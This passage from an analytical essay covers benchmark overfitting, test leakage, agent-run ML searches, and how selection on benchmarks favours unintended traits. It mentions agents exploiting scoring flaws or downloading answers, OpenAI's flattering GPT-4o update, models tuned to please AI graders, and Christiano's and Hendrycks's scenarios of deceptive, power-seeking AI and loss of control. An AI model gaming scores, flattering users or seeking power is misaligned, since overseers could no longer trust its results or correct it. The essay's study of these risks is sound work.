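A submission limit does little to stop a team from scoring well by luck, as the ImageNet figures show. It mainly restricts how much developers can tune their models to the test set, and it gives competing teams the same amount of feedback. To enforce it, organisers must know which accounts belong to the same team. ImageNet's organisers noticed Baidu's pattern only on 14 May, the day after the excess submissions ended and nearly six months after they began.

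A hidden final test set needs to be large as well as secret. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when a test set is very small, contestants can more easily work out which examples belong to the public part and tune to them. Hiding the test set also doesn't help if the same answers are on a public website, as they may have been for PetFinder.

Minixhofer proposed that Kaggle make every solution public. Kaggle's rules already required winners to put their code under an open-source licence but not to publish it, which he called a loophole. Publication would let rivals, who have a strong incentive to find hidden answers, search the code for them. It would work less well for a large neural network, which can store answers in its weights, where reading the code would not reveal them.

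Organisers can't normally run a commercial language model on their own computers, so they have to send it the questions. ARC Prize calls a test set semi-private if its organisers don't publish it but do send it to outside companies' models. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath by hand through the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's servers received even the Tier 4 questions that Epoch AI had not shared with the company. Epoch AI avoided sending questions to DeepSeek by running DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, on another firm's servers. A company that kept the questions would still need to solve them, because the organisers don't send the answers.

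Sculley and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat a test as leaked once they have put it online or sent it to a model. They recommend contests with new tasks, in which all teams compete during the same limited period. This blocks most forms of advance access, but nobody can fairly repeat the test on next year's models. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which sells this kind of contest, and their examples show that careful organisers often leak answers anyway. A contest also needs checking after the prizes are awarded, since BestPetting had been first on Kaggle's private leaderboard for nine months before Minixhofer read the code.

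Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Epoch AI now discloses on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also discloses that xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4, and says it would have published the result whatever the score. Readers who know about such arrangements can look for scores on the held-back problems, or give more weight to benchmarks that no competitor owns. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath needed to know earlier, while they could still decline to take part.

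## When AI agents run the search

People have long used programs to help choose designs by their scores. After grid search, the simplest method is random search, which draws hyperparameters at random from ranges set by a person. Bayesian optimisation uses past results to estimate which settings are promising and tries those next. In neural architecture search, the program also chooses the network's structure, including its operations and how they connect. Some versions create new designs by altering or combining earlier ones that scored well, while others reduce computation by sharing weights among candidate networks.

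These methods all choose from options that people listed beforehand. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, points out that architecture search usually doesn't change the training schedule, the data processing or the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). An agent built on a language model can edit the training code, so it can change any of these in ways that nobody listed.

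### One agent loop, step by step

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent tries to improve the training of a language model. The guide *Autoresearch* describes the cycle:

1. The agent reads a page of instructions and thinks of a change, such as using ten layers.
2. It edits the training file and saves the new version.
3. It trains the model for five minutes.
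4. It reads off the validation score, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better.
5. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. It logs the result in both cases and starts again.

The agent is not allowed to change the code that loads the data or calculates the score. It runs about 12 experiments an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), or about 100 overnight. This is the same hill climbing as grad student descent, except that the log also records the failures, which human researchers rarely publish.

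### Architecture and tuning in 10,469 experiments

Li ran two agents, built on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 27 days on a larger version of this loop. Their task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. They could combine six backbones (large pretrained networks that turn video frames into numbers) with five encoders that relate the frames over time, and with many loss functions and training settings. They completed 10,469 experiments.

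Li asked whether the agents were searching for architectures or just tuning hyperparameters. In 838 experiments from the last part of the campaign, the choice of backbone and encoder accounted for 94% of the variation in scores. On a second collision dataset, architecture accounted for 75%, and a different backbone won.

The 94% is the share of the variation in scores that architecture explained, not the share of the improvement that came from it. A few very poor backbones can make architecture look decisive even if it matters little among the good ones. When Li took equal numbers of experiments from each combination, the share fell to 50%. Among experiments with the winning backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. The main architectural discovery was therefore the single choice to use a backbone made for video instead of still images.

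The best of the 172 random configurations Li trained also used V-JEPA 2. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for random search. But the agents had already completed about 7,500 other experiments before Li fixed the last of several bugs and started counting. Random search started from nothing, so the comparison favors the agents.

The agents chose among thousands of models by their scores on only about 150 validation videos, a tenth of the 1,500 in the dataset. The five best configurations in Li's main table are within two points of each other, probably too close to rank. Across the experiments, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.71.

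*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) found that classical methods consistently beat language-model agents on autoresearch when the list of hyperparameters was fixed. The agents had trouble keeping track of what earlier trials had shown. A hybrid that gave a language model the classical optimiser's internal state did best. These findings fit Li's results reasonably well, since knowing that a video task calls for a video backbone is a different skill from finding the best learning rate.

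### Validation scores and hidden scores on Kaggle tasks

MLE-bench enters agents in 75 past Kaggle contests and compares their results with those of the human contestants. An agent normally submits the model with the best validation score. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) calculated how agents would have done by submitting the model with the best hidden test score instead. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), the share of attempts that earned a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. That gap somewhat overstates the harm from selecting by validation score, because the best test score is partly luck (the winner's curse).

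Results got worse when agents searched for longer, and earlier researchers had blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected the scoring instead. Each agent usually splits the data and calculates its own validation scores, so a lucky split or a bug can make a bad model look excellent. In one case a bug produced perfect scores, and nothing the agent tried afterwards could beat them.

They therefore set aside two fixed portions of the labelled data, each a tenth of the total. A separate program scored every model on one portion and told the agents only the score. It used the other portion once, to choose the final model. The table gives the average percentage of human contestants whom the agents outperformed in 30 contests:

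| Who scored the models during the search | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents themselves | 43.4% | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| A separate program, on fixed hidden data | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

The agents that scored themselves stopped improving after a day, but with standard errors of about four points, they did not clearly get worse. The agents with fixed hidden scoring kept improving. The gap between their chosen model and the one with the best test score was about four points after 24 hours and slightly smaller after 72. Choosing the final model using the portion of the data used during the search worked almost as well as using the untouched portion. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scoring, not overfitting, had caused the earlier decline.

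They have good evidence against severe overfitting, which would have made test results fall, but mild overfitting could have only slowed the improvement. The searches also made few queries. On demanding tasks, an agent with one GPU tries about 1 to 20 models a day, so an agent with eight GPUs would try about 24 to 480 in 72 hours.

Longer searches on cheaper tasks give similar results. Bertran and colleagues let agents make up to several hundred queries on each of eight datasets, and validation scores stayed close to scores on unseen data throughout. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, went further. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier of forest types in each of 200 rounds, so one evaluation set received up to 1,600 queries. In the simplest version, the program kept the best change whenever it raised the score:

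| Evaluation examples | True gain | Overstatement | Accepted changes that did not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points | 75 of about 390 |
| 10,000 | 7.19 points | 0.15 points | 71 of about 426 |

Nearly a fifth of the accepted changes were useless or harmful on fresh data, but the search as a whole made almost as much progress as it appeared to. The worst-case rate √(k/n), with k = 1,600 queries on n = 2,000 examples, allows an error of 89 percentage points.

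### Whether the agents' methods work elsewhere

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gains on one set of tasks carry over to others, using a program that rewrites a research agent's code. In eight days the program proposed 99 rewrites and kept the seven that improved the agent's average score on the selection tasks, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent also beat the original on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. It matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

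The last two accepted rewrites are less convincing. The version before them scored higher than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks, so those rewrites probably helped with the selection tasks more than with research in general.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on inventing new methods instead of getting good results on one dataset. It gave agents 140 tasks, each to improve one component of a machine learning system, and tested every submission in at least three settings. On each measure, the worst of several human-designed methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods averaged 42.6 overall rather than 50 because different methods win on different measures. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after up to three tests. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so the gap to human methods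 may have closed.

Lyu and colleagues' results on transfer are likely to stay relevant for longer. When agents refined a method over a few attempts, the strong agents also improved in a setting chosen to be unlike the others. The heavier forms of optimisation were an evolutionary search and a procedure that keeps training the language model on its own results, each with access to only two of three settings. Scores held steady or rose in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one. Lyu and colleagues tried this on only a few tasks, but one would expect this pattern if the optimisation was too heavy for the variety of the tests.

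*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did not let agents use the final test during the search. Agents had four hours to improve the training code of a research project and could check a quick substitute measure as often as they liked. A separate program then used the new code to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored it. On a scale where 0.1 is the project's original method and 1 is a perfect result, 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 scored below 0.1. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck, since a change with no real effect should score below the original about half the time. Other changes may have helped in short training runs but not in long ones.

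Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted hyperparameters, training budgets or model size without changing how the model learns. These averaged 0.126, while the other 122 averaged 0.226. Li's agents could pick a better backbone from a list, but many agents given an open choice still mostly tuned these settings.

### A team's year and an agent system's day

Automation raises k, the number of queries in the worst-case bounds. A programmer writing for HackerNoon estimates that a person can run 10 to 15 experiments by hand on a good day. Five people each running ten a day, 220 days a year, would make 11,000 queries a year. Li's system averaged 388 a day and would reach that total in about four weeks.

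Suppose also that every run returns a score on the same 10,000 test examples. Ignoring constants, the possible errors in percentage points are:

| Source of queries | Queries | Models fixed in advance | Adaptive models, exact scores | Ladder, which reveals only clear records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent system, one day | 388 | 2.4 | 19.7 | 11.5 |
| Five people, one year | 11,000 | 3.1 | 100 | 12.3 |
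| Agent system, one year | 141,620 | 3.4 | 100 | 12.8 |

With exact scores, the worst-case guarantee runs out after 11 months for the team and 26 days for the agents. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, it would run out for the agents after 31 hours. But if earlier scores had little influence on later designs, 13 times as many queries would add only about 0.4 points to the possible error. Sun and colleagues reported overstatements of less than half a point, which suggests that agents have so far been much closer to this case than to the worst case.

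The estimate depends heavily on how long each training run takes. Both people and agents make far fewer queries when one model takes days to train. Running more copies of an agent raises the estimate, and a hundred copies of autoresearch could make 28,800 queries in a day.

### Rules for agents and for the people running them

Agents pose other risks besides making more queries. An agent can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of building a better model. Its full log also contains the scores from failed attempts, which are required for a majority-vote attack. A single mistake can affect thousands of runs. One of Li's bugs caused the system to evaluate 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set, and people rather than the agents eventually found it.

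Agents are easier to keep away from a test set than people are. Bertran and colleagues stored the validation examples outside the agents' workspace, where the agents could not read them. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a forecasting study in which the researchers assembled the final test data only after the search had ended. That data covered 2017 to 2025, though, so the language model's training data may have included information about those years. The paper also recommends cutting off internet access, since an agent might otherwise download the answers.

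Sun and colleagues designed a stricter rule, which tells the agent only whether it accepted a change. The evidence for a change must be strong enough to account for every possible sequence of earlier decisions, as in the proof for the Ladder. In round 100, after two accepted changes with eight candidates per round, there are 310,464 such sequences. In their trials, the rule accepted no useless changes, and the final gains were about as large as those from keeping the best candidate.

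The rule succeeded partly because a few big steps supplied most of the gain and the agent could develop its ideas on another 20,000 examples. If the old and new systems disagreed on 10% of examples, then by Sun and colleagues' formula a change in round 100 would need to be worth about 5.5 points to be reliably accepted with 2,000 examples, or about 2.5 points with 10,000. On a mature benchmark, where records rise by tenths of a point, the rule would accept very few changes.

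The engineer Vijay Janapa Reddi, writing in Computer Architecture Today, wants competitions for agents to limit queries, fix in advance when a search must stop, and confirm results on data from outside the search. Software can enforce these rules on an agent, but not on its owners. If a lab runs 50 searches, scores the result of each on the sealed test, and publishes the best one, it has used the test to choose its result, even if no agent ever saw the test.

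## What selection on benchmarks favours besides the score

A laboratory that keeps the model with the highest score also keeps that model's other traits, such as how readily it guesses and how it talks to users. If one of those traits helped raise the score, selection makes it more common, even if nobody wants it. Some researchers have argued that this kind of selection could do great harm even if no AI system has a goal of its own.

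### The argument and the people who make it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, separate what people optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A language model can have a habit that raises benchmark scores without containing any representation of the score, much as a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. The argument then runs as follows:

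1. Developers choose models by a score that stands in for what they want.
2. Some traits raise the score without serving the purpose behind it.
3. Models with those traits win more often, and other developers copy the winners.
4. The traits spread, although no researcher intended them and no model pursues them.
5. If a trait does harm that the score doesn't register, selection keeps strengthening it.

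The best-known version is Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at getting what they want, such as fewer crimes. People would notice the difference and fix their measures for a while, but eventually the systems and their effects would become too complicated for that, and people would slowly lose control of where society was heading. He was writing about AI systems throughout the economy, not about leaderboards. The second half of his essay describes a separate danger, AI systems that seek influence, which unlike the first requires something like goals inside the model.

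Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), applies the conditions for Darwinian selection to AI agents that compete for use by companies and armies. In his account, deceptive or power-seeking agents could spread because they outcompete others, without any developer deliberately choosing those traits. Agents spread by being adopted, so a benchmark score matters only if it affects adoption. The selection process has no goals, though the harmful agents it favours may well have them.

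The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein treats overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law and proposes a stronger version: if people optimize a proxy effectively enough, the thing they care about eventually gets worse. He offers this mainly as an analogy between machine learning and social institutions, and suggests remedies such as adding noise or stopping early. His law has not held for image benchmarks so far. After years of competition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models with higher scores were also better on new images. The law could still hold for traits that a benchmark doesn't score, but researchers have to check each of those traits separately.

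### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Guessing is the clearest measured example of a behaviour that benchmarks reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined how ten popular benchmarks, including MATH and SWE-bench, score a model that answers "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, the same as for a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented details.

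Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will be right about ten times and wrong about 3,640 times, and it will finish about ten points ahead of a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

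Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The deduction is one point for t = 0.5, three points for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as two) and nine points for t = 0.9.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

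| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, which gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to ordinary text already produces wrong guesses, before any benchmark is involved. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They claim that right-or-wrong scoring on benchmarks then keeps developers from removing the guessing. They support this claim with the arithmetic and the list of scoring rules, which show the incentive but not how strongly developers have responded to it.

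In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions whose main score penalises wrong answers. All but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, which is 100% for a model that always guesses.

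In autumn 2026 the rate varied widely among the leading models. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put it at 15% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In November, after revising the questions, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google and OpenAI compete on many of the same benchmarks, so selection by score evidently doesn't force their models to the same rate.

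Caution may have a price, though. Artificial Analysis also gives the accuracy of the September models, and the shares of wrong and missing answers follow from the two figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Published net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | about 19% | about 18% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | about 7.5% | about 42.5% | 42 |

Astra leads Argon by 13 points on accuracy alone. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the two are nearly level, and with a three-point penalty, Argon leads by about 21. Some of Astra's lead on accuracy may reflect what the models know rather than how readily they guess, but which model looks better still depends on the penalty.

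Kalai and colleagues doubted that separate tests for hallucination would achieve much while most other tests rewarded guessing. They contrast guessing with the habit of opening answers with "Certainly", which a single test could eliminate because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Hallucination rates have since fallen a long way. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, compared with 15% for Argon in September. I would not credit the new hallucination test with all of this, since customers dislike invented facts too. But it seems that developers can reduce guessing a good deal without waiting for every benchmark to change its scoring.

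The main rankings have also started to count hallucination. In the October 2026 version of its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not hallucinating. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Argon's caution in September would have added 1.8 index points and its lower accuracy would have subtracted 1.3. Argon would therefore have gained only 0.5 points overall for giving fewer than half as many wrong answers.

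Companies can also choose which measure of a trait to advertise. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, later revised to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The 51% from Artificial Analysis comes from a different measure, so the figures don't contradict each other, but on their own they give very different impressions of the model.

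### Length, formatting and flattery

When people judge answers by eye, selection can favour whatever makes an answer look good. In 2024 three of Arena's researchers, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, estimated how much style influenced its voters. They replaced the rating difference Rᵢ − Rⱼ in Arena's formula with

Rᵢ − Rⱼ + β · (style of answer i − style of answer j)

where style covers the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, each with its own β. Length mattered by far the most. With style held equal, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This correction may remove too much, because a longer answer is sometimes longer for a good reason.

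In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues told the same model to be either brief or wordy. Its win rate against a fixed opponent ranged from about 23% to 64%, although its knowledge hadn't changed. The judge was another language model, which stood in for human voters.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analysed human preference data used for training and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and so did the models that developers train to imitate human judgments. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding wordiness and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrications.

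In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By the company's account, the update did well on its standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead, and none of the tests it used to decide on the launch measured flattery. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they said.

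OpenAI's flattering model closely fits the argument about unintended traits. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for a model that flattered users, and the model did not need a goal of pleasing people to do so. However, the selection came from approval ratings and user trials rather than a public benchmark. There is much stronger evidence that Arena votes reward length than that they have made released models more flattering.

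### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Selecting models on safety benchmarks can also favour capability, because more capable models score higher on many of them. Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's scores on standard tests into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On others, such as tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

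A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate closely with capability, since truthful answers, for example, require knowledge. But if capability explains 80% of the variation in a safety score, choosing models by that score mostly means choosing the more capable ones, which developers were already doing. A company can then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

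More recent results show that a test can distinguish general ability from a tendency to guess. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index, yet Astra's hallucination rate was more than three times Argon's. Two models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but general ability clearly didn't determine how often these two guessed.

A safety score may also fail to measure the right thing. Lotfi and colleagues point out that decades of use have given people reason to trust capability benchmarks, but that nobody has shown refusal rates or bias scores to be similarly trustworthy. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who runs the test, but people have to agree on what "aligned" or "interpretable" means before they can score it, and some reasonable definitions of fairness contradict each other. Selecting strongly on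 an early measure would then favour whichever definition caught on first.

### Ideas that score badly at first

Selection also discards ideas that might have become useful later, which is the main concern of Lotfi and colleagues. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where a trait that evolved for one function becomes important for another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals later became part of the middle ear. Scientific ideas can find new uses too, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. When one rule decides which work gets published and funded, ideas that do badly under that rule don't survive long enough to find those uses.

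A new AI method had to compete with methods that had years of tuning and software behind them, so its inventors needed most of a new set of tools as well as a good idea. Neural networks lost ground to a rival method, support vector machines, in the late 1990s. Neural translation existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many more years. The mathematics used to train today's networks appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors, work that no AI benchmark would have rewarded.

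They think this matters most for safety, because nobody knows which ideas safety research will need. They don't claim that benchmarks produce dangerous models. They propose that conferences rank papers separately on several criteria and accept the best from each list, and that organisers choose partly at random among submissions of nearly equal merit.

All their examples eventually succeeded, and they concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost for good. They compare the problem to conserving species without knowing which will prove useful. I find the history less persuasive than they do. Neural networks may have lost in the 1990s because computers were too slow and datasets too small, in which case the benchmarks were right at the time, and a benchmark, ImageNet, brought them back in 2012. The argument about safety is stronger because it doesn't depend on this history, only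 on the premise that current safety measures are unproven. The results of Ren and colleagues give that premise some support.

### How far this supports a catastrophe

The evidence from ImageNot and the rebuilt test sets supports defenders of benchmarks who say that selection has mostly produced real skill, but it doesn't show that the models have no unwanted traits. Accuracy on SimpleQA also reflects real skill, but o4-mini answered three-quarters of the questions wrongly.

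They can also point out that benchmarks don't last. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index because models had saturated it. But replacing a benchmark does little about a pressure that the new one shares. A developer who moves from one right-or-wrong benchmark to another is still selecting for models that guess.

The best reply is that developers can select against a trait once somebody has measured it. Hallucination rates fell, Arena began correcting for style, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model. But these traits were all fairly easy to detect. Anyone can look up a fact or count the words in an answer, and users noticed the flattery almost at once.

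A catastrophe would require a trait that does severe damage and that people notice too late or can't remove without giving up too much. None of the measured cases comes close to that. They support Christiano's claim that selection spreads traits nobody intended, which was already the easiest part of his argument to believe. They don't show that people will lose the ability to correct their measures, and so far people have corrected them. Hendrycks's prediction needs different evidence, about which agents companies adopt and keep.

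Christiano's concern is more plausible for work that people can't easily check, such as a long research report or a large change to a program. Developers often use AI to grade such work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. That is one commentator's impression, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the new models needed work to make them nicer to use. A better test would be to have experts re-examine graded work months later, when its mistakes have had time to surface. If the graders' scores kept rising over successive models but the experts' later verdicts did not improve, that would support Christiano's argument with evidence it now lacks.
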